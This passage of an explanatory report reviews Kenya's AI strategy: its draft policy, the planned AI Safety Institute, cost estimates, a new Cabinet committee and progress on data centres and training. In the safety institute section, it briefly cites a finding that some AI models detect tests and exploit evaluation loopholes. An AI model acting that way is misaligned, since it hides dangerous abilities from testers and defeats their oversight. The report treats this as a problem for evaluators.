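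Foreign companies might avoid some duplication if they already comply with equivalent rules at home. The Cabinet Secretary would judge whether those rules are equivalent, using criteria the government has yet to write. This would give Kabogo or his successor considerable power over foreign AI companies. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at the firm Bowmans, also describe plans to keep the most critical systems on computers inside Kenya.

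#### The safety institute

The draft names the strategy's safety institute the Kenya AI Safety Institute and defines its job more clearly. The institute would test AI models, track incidents and carry out "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Ogada writes that it would assess high-risk systems for bias, security and ethics before companies deploy them widely. A steering committee and a new national council, which Ngugi describes as the central regulator, would sit above the institute.

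Testing is harder than this job description suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, found that some models can tell a test from real use and can exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the government's ICT Security Directorate, told a meeting on the report at Daystar University that threats were growing as fast as AI itself, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

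A new institute in Nairobi would face this problem with fewer specialists and less computing power than similar institutes in richer countries. It could still do useful work that those institutes are unlikely to do, such as checking how models behave in Kiswahili and other Kenyan languages.

#### Legal force and status

As Issaias and Khaoma point out, the draft policy does not create legal obligations by itself. The ministry intends it to guide a later AI Governance Act, which would also settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Kenya has therefore returned to the strategy's order of policy before law, more than a year after Kabogo's deadline for a bill.

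After the consultation, Ngugi expected the draft to go to the Cabinet and then be officially published. It was probably still unfinished in early December 2026, when the Senate committee reportedly advised waiting for a national policy.

Kabogo's reported remarks don't cover AI-enabled cyber threats such as deepfakes, but a government technical committee has proposed a national framework to counter them. Whitehead (2026) reported the proposal on 4 December in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*. That leaves about eight months to approve the framework and put it into practice before the election.

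## What has the ministry done with the strategy since the launch?

By December 2026 the ministry had published a plan for carrying out the strategy and started a second programme with European partners. The Cabinet had set up a committee on AI, and the government had picked the first 10,000 public servants for AI training. There is little sign yet of the strategy's big construction projects, and it is unclear who will pay for them.

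| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The government-backed Qubit Hub opens in Nairobi for AI research |
| November 2025 | The ministry starts drafting a national AI policy |
| January 2026 | The ministry publishes a roadmap for the strategy |
| 30 June 2026 | The Cabinet forms a committee on AI and approves an outsourcing policy |
| 17 July 2026 | Kabogo speaks at an AI conference in Shanghai |
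| 21 July 2026 | The ministry opens a consultation on the draft AI policy |
| Early December 2026 | Techweez reports the launch of the Digital Transformation Center's second phase |

### Promotion at home and abroad

Kabogo spoke in Shanghai at a forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Ogada's article in The Star, dated 24 July 2026, includes a photograph of him speaking there but does not describe the speech. The article identifies him as Cabinet Secretary. There is no sign that he has left since, so he probably still holds the office.

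Other officials have done much of the international work. In December 2025 Kenya led member states at the United Nations Environment Assembly in adopting the first global resolution to link AI governance with environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The Kenyan official it quotes is Thigo, the technology envoy, who is outside Kabogo's ministry. In July 2026 Nairobi hosted an AI course for public-sector leaders from 20 countries, according to the UN Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026).

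The main message has changed little. At the launch Kabogo said Kenya would be a creator of AI and not only a consumer, and Thigo later spoke of Kenya moving from "merely a user to a creator of technology". In July 2026 Kabogo put more emphasis on protecting citizens, but he was presenting a policy that deals largely with safeguards, which may explain the difference.

The choice of partners has widened. European donors paid for the strategy, but the ministry's *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) recommends more cooperation along the Belt and Road (China's overseas infrastructure programme). It also uses China as one of five national case studies and suggests training courses from Huawei alongside those from Microsoft and Coursera. *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (Etyang, 2026) reports that the Cabinet authorised talks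 on a long-term economic partnership with China at the same meeting that created the AI committee. Those talks cover trade and investment generally, and the article does not mention AI as part of them.

### The Sh152 billion estimate

On the day of the launch, Kimani reported that the government would need at least 152 billion Kenyan shillings to carry out the strategy by 2030, and that digital infrastructure would take half. The Standard puts the total at about $1.18 billion. The sums work out as follows:

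| | Shillings | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Whole strategy | 152 billion | 1.18 billion |
| Digital infrastructure | 76 billion | 590 million |
| Average per year over five years | 30.4 billion | 236 million |

The source of the estimate is unclear. Kimani credits it to "the report", which would normally mean the strategy, but the strategy's project tables have no costs. The tables in the January draft, reposted as *Kenya National AI Strategy Draft for Public Validation* (2025), have columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but not for costs. The roadmap's list of projects, published ten months after the launch, has no costs either. The figure may come from a separate costing paper or a briefing for journalists.

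Without that paper, it is impossible to tell which projects the estimate covers. It almost certainly leaves out the chip factory as the strategy describes it, because a factory for advanced AI chips costs more than $10 billion, several times the estimate for the entire strategy. Either the ministry had something much smaller in mind, or nobody had worked out what the factory would cost.

The ministry also does not seem to have published how much of its budget goes to the strategy, so the gap between need and funding can't be calculated. The Standard reported in March 2026 that the government had not fully settled how to finance the plan. If most of the Sh152 billion is still unspent, the government would need close to Sh38 billion a year for the remaining four years.

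Foreign programmes are small compared with the strategy's estimated cost. The first phase of the Digital Transformation Center was worth about Sh4 billion, according to The Independent's *EU launches center to support Kenya’s transition toward digital economy*. That is less than 3% of the estimate, and the money also went to work unrelated to AI. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI projects across Africa, which is less than the estimated cost of Kenya's strategy alone.

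AI research in Kenya also depends on foreign money. In *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*, Thiga (2026), who directs information technology at Egerton University, found that most of the funding comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. Kenya's National Research Fund called for AI proposals in 2025, but Thiga notes that international support is often larger than such schemes. The strategy's goal of making Kenya a net exporter of AI therefore depends on research funded mostly from abroad.

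### The Cabinet committee on AI

The Cabinet, chaired by President Ruto, created the Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 30 June 2026. The committee's job is to steer the strategy, coordinate AI policy across government and oversee the rules for using AI responsibly. The Cabinet also wants it to promote innovation, better public services and jobs. Neither Etyang nor CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* names the committee's members, so it is unclear whether Kabogo sits on it or chairs it.

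Such a committee makes sense because Kabogo's ministry can't carry out the strategy alone. AI lessons in schools need the education ministry, and data centres need a reliable electricity supply. The strategy lists fragmented, uncoordinated work on AI as one of Kenya's limitations. CIPIT argues that the committee could settle disputes between ministries over responsibilities and resources, choose which flagship projects come first and check progress against the 2030 deadline.

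However, the Cabinet took 15 months after the launch to create the committee, and more bodies may follow. Besides the steering committee and council, the draft AI policy proposes a secretariat in Kabogo's ministry and several technical working groups. These bodies could divide the work sensibly, with ministers making the political decisions and specialists handling the details, but they could also reproduce the fragmentation that the Cabinet wants to end. CIPIT, whose own staff helped write the strategy, calls the committee an important step but says its value will depend on whether it effectively connects the Cabinet with the people who deliver projects.

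At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved the national outsourcing policy. According to Etyang, the government expects the policy to create thousands of good jobs for young people and cites a projection that the global outsourcing market will exceed Sh68 trillion by 2030. The forecasts of automation in outsourcing make those jobs less certain.

### The second phase of the Digital Transformation Center

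The strategy was drafted during the center's first phase, which ran from 2021 to 2025, according to GIZ's *Digital Transformation Center Kenya promotes digital transformation*. The next phase runs from 2026 to 2029, with Germany, France, Estonia and the EU as partners. France seems to be the newcomer, since Estonia had helped launch the first phase.

Tanui led the preparations for the ministry. In June 2026 he met a delegation from the four partners to discuss open-source software, outsourcing and closer ties between Kenyan and European companies, according to TechAfrica News' *Kenya Deepens EU Digital Cooperation on AI* (2026).

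The new phase combines AI governance, digital jobs and public digital systems in one programme. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya, EU deepen digital collaboration* describes its purpose as turning strategy into practical steps with measurable results. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya’s Digital Transformation Center Enters Phase II With Delivery as the Test*, gives examples of these results: a citizen gets a licence faster, a graduate finds remote work, or a hospital handles patient data more safely. He points out that Kenya's AI strategy, cloud policy and related laws do not yet show whether any of this is happening.

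These are better tests than the number of policies published, and the partners could meet some of them at modest cost. But the programme's three subjects don't include data centres, the expensive part of the strategy, so Kenya will have to find most of the money for them elsewhere, even if the second phase is several times larger than the first.

### Progress on the main projects

The roadmap is the clearest guide to what the ministry now intends to build. It sorts projects into two periods, 2026–2027 and 2028–2030, and in places it is frank about how far Kenya has to go. It also contains careless errors, such as attributing the Government AI Readiness Index, in which Kenya came 93rd, to Stanford University instead of the consultancy Oxford Insights.

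| Project | Target | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | Three within five years | Sites and periods chosen |
| Chip factory | One within five years | Absent from the roadmap's project list |
| AI training for public servants | 300,000 by 2030 | First 10,000 selected |
| Local digital hubs | 1,450 | Number in operation unclear |

#### Data centres and chips

The roadmap schedules the first new AI data centre for 2026–2027 in Baringo, a county in the Rift Valley. In the same period, the government would upgrade its existing data centre at Konza, the technology city it is building south-east of Nairobi. A second new centre, in Nairobi, would follow in 2028–2030. The strategy's three AI data centres are therefore probably the two new ones and the upgraded centre at Konza.

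It is unclear whether construction has begun in Baringo. The roadmap lists poor power supply and high electricity prices as major barriers, and proposes using geothermal energy from the Rift Valley. It also says that modular, factory-built units can cut the time to set up a data centre from at least ten months to three or less. The ministry could still meet its 2027 date with such units if it has the money and electricity.

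Kenya lacks enough data centre capacity to train large AI models, according to the roadmap. The ministry therefore plans for developers to adapt existing language models to Kenya's needs in 2026–2027 and to train models locally only in 2028–2030. For the next year at least, Kabogo's promise that Kenya will create AI mostly means improving models that others have built.

The chip factory is not in the roadmap's table of contents or its list of projects. Leaving it out would be sensible, but the ministry does not seem to have announced that it has dropped the idea, and it may have left the factory for later.

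#### Skills

The roadmap sets a target of training 350,000 teachers, 300,000 public servants and 10,000 specialists by 2030. The government's own training project has a smaller long-term goal of 100,000 public servants, and 66% of the first 10,000 were ready to begin, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya unveils AI skilling project for 100,000 public servants*. That is about 6,600 people, or 2% of the roadmap's target for public servants. The figure does not show how many have completed the training.

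The project's leaders also plan to share their methods and materials with 37 other African countries. This fits the strategy's aim of regional leadership, but sharing them would be more useful once Kenya can show that its graduates do their jobs better.

#### Hubs and connections

It is unclear how many of the 1,450 local digital hubs that Kabogo pledged are now operating. Nairobi has over 50 innovation labs and hubs, including the Qubit Hub, but these serve researchers and start-ups more than the general public. According to the roadmap, such labs are short of advanced equipment and skilled researchers, often depend on foreign donors, and are scarce outside the capital.

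The best evidence of physical progress is fibre-optic cable. The government has laid 2,193 km of a planned 2,500 km under a programme for 19 underserved counties. Few homes benefit directly so far, since only about 12% of households have fixed broadband. The roadmap also targets 5G coverage for 80% of the population by 2030, which Nation's *Real test lies ahead for Kenya's new AI roadmap* calls ambitious because of the investment it would take.

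#### Evaluation

The ministry has made more progress on documents than on construction. Besides the draft AI policy, it produced a draft national data governance policy in May 2026, which the strategy's data pillar had called for. Nobody has yet evaluated the strategy as a whole. In April 2026, Kenya's national contact point added it to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies, where the entry lists an evaluation as still to come. The strategy has plenty of indicators, but many are simple counts, such as the number of universities with a common course on AI, and would not measure how much anyone had learned.

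### How digital the government already is

In June 2026, Kabogo said that only 12% of 6,000 services across ministries, agencies and county governments were fully digital and 58% were not digital at all, as Nyarangi reported in *Kabogo: 58 per cent of government services not digitised*. That means about 720 services were fully digital and 3,480 were not digital at all. The remaining 1,800 or so were presumably partly digital.

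Three months later, *Kenya Has 22,000 Digital Services but Still Face a Manual Backend* (Ngugi, 2026) reported a much higher total of more than 22,000 digitised services. The two totals can't count the same things, and Ngugi's may include each form or payment as a separate service. But the underlying problem is the same in both accounts. Ngugi writes that manual systems behind the websites still slow people down. For example, a citizen may apply online and then wait while an official processes the application by hand.

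This limits what AI can do for public services. A chatbot can explain how to apply for a permit, but it can't check the progress of an application kept on paper. For many offices, ordinary software and tidy records would help more than AI, and AI tools would need both anyway.

### Critics and the government's answer

Some critics want Kenya to move faster, while others fear waste. Nabiswa, in *Kenya urged to scale AI beyond pilot projects*, reports a call to take AI past small trials. The main example is farming, where AI could help the government forecast the weather and make faster, better decisions. Were, in *Why Kenya's artificial intelligence rush could end in expensive failure*, observes that AI now comes up in practically every board meeting and strategy session.

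The two complaints are compatible if the government expands the trials that work and stops those that don't. To do that, it needs published trial results, which are hard to find. The pregnancy chatbot and the audio farming advice would be good places to start, because health workers and farmers could soon tell whether the advice was useful.

Michael Michie, who runs the technology company EverseTech, is more concerned about the terms of foreign investment. He told The Standard that affordable computing power is one of the biggest barriers for Kenyan start-ups and researchers, and that money from the Emirates could help. He wants Kenya to insist that partnerships build local skills and infrastructure, allow local control where necessary, and benefit the wider economy. His conditions would apply equally to Chinese and European partners.

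In a Nation commentary on the roadmap, the media consultant Kiprono writes that the plan's success depends partly on funding that lasts beyond political cycles. The 2027 election comes before most of the projects are due, and a new government could cancel a planned data centre much more easily than one under construction.

The government has replied confidently. In July 2026 Susan Mang'eni, the Principal Secretary for small businesses, said officials wanted to bring AI into business and industry as well as regulate it. Capital FM quotes her as saying of the strategy, "to me that shows that we are ready." She also pointed to Kenya's widespread use of mobile technology and to public investment in fibre and innovation hubs. These are advantages, especially for small firms that can use AI on a phone. But having a strategy is weak evidence that Kenya is ready, and Kabogo had said a month earlier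 that most government services were not digital.
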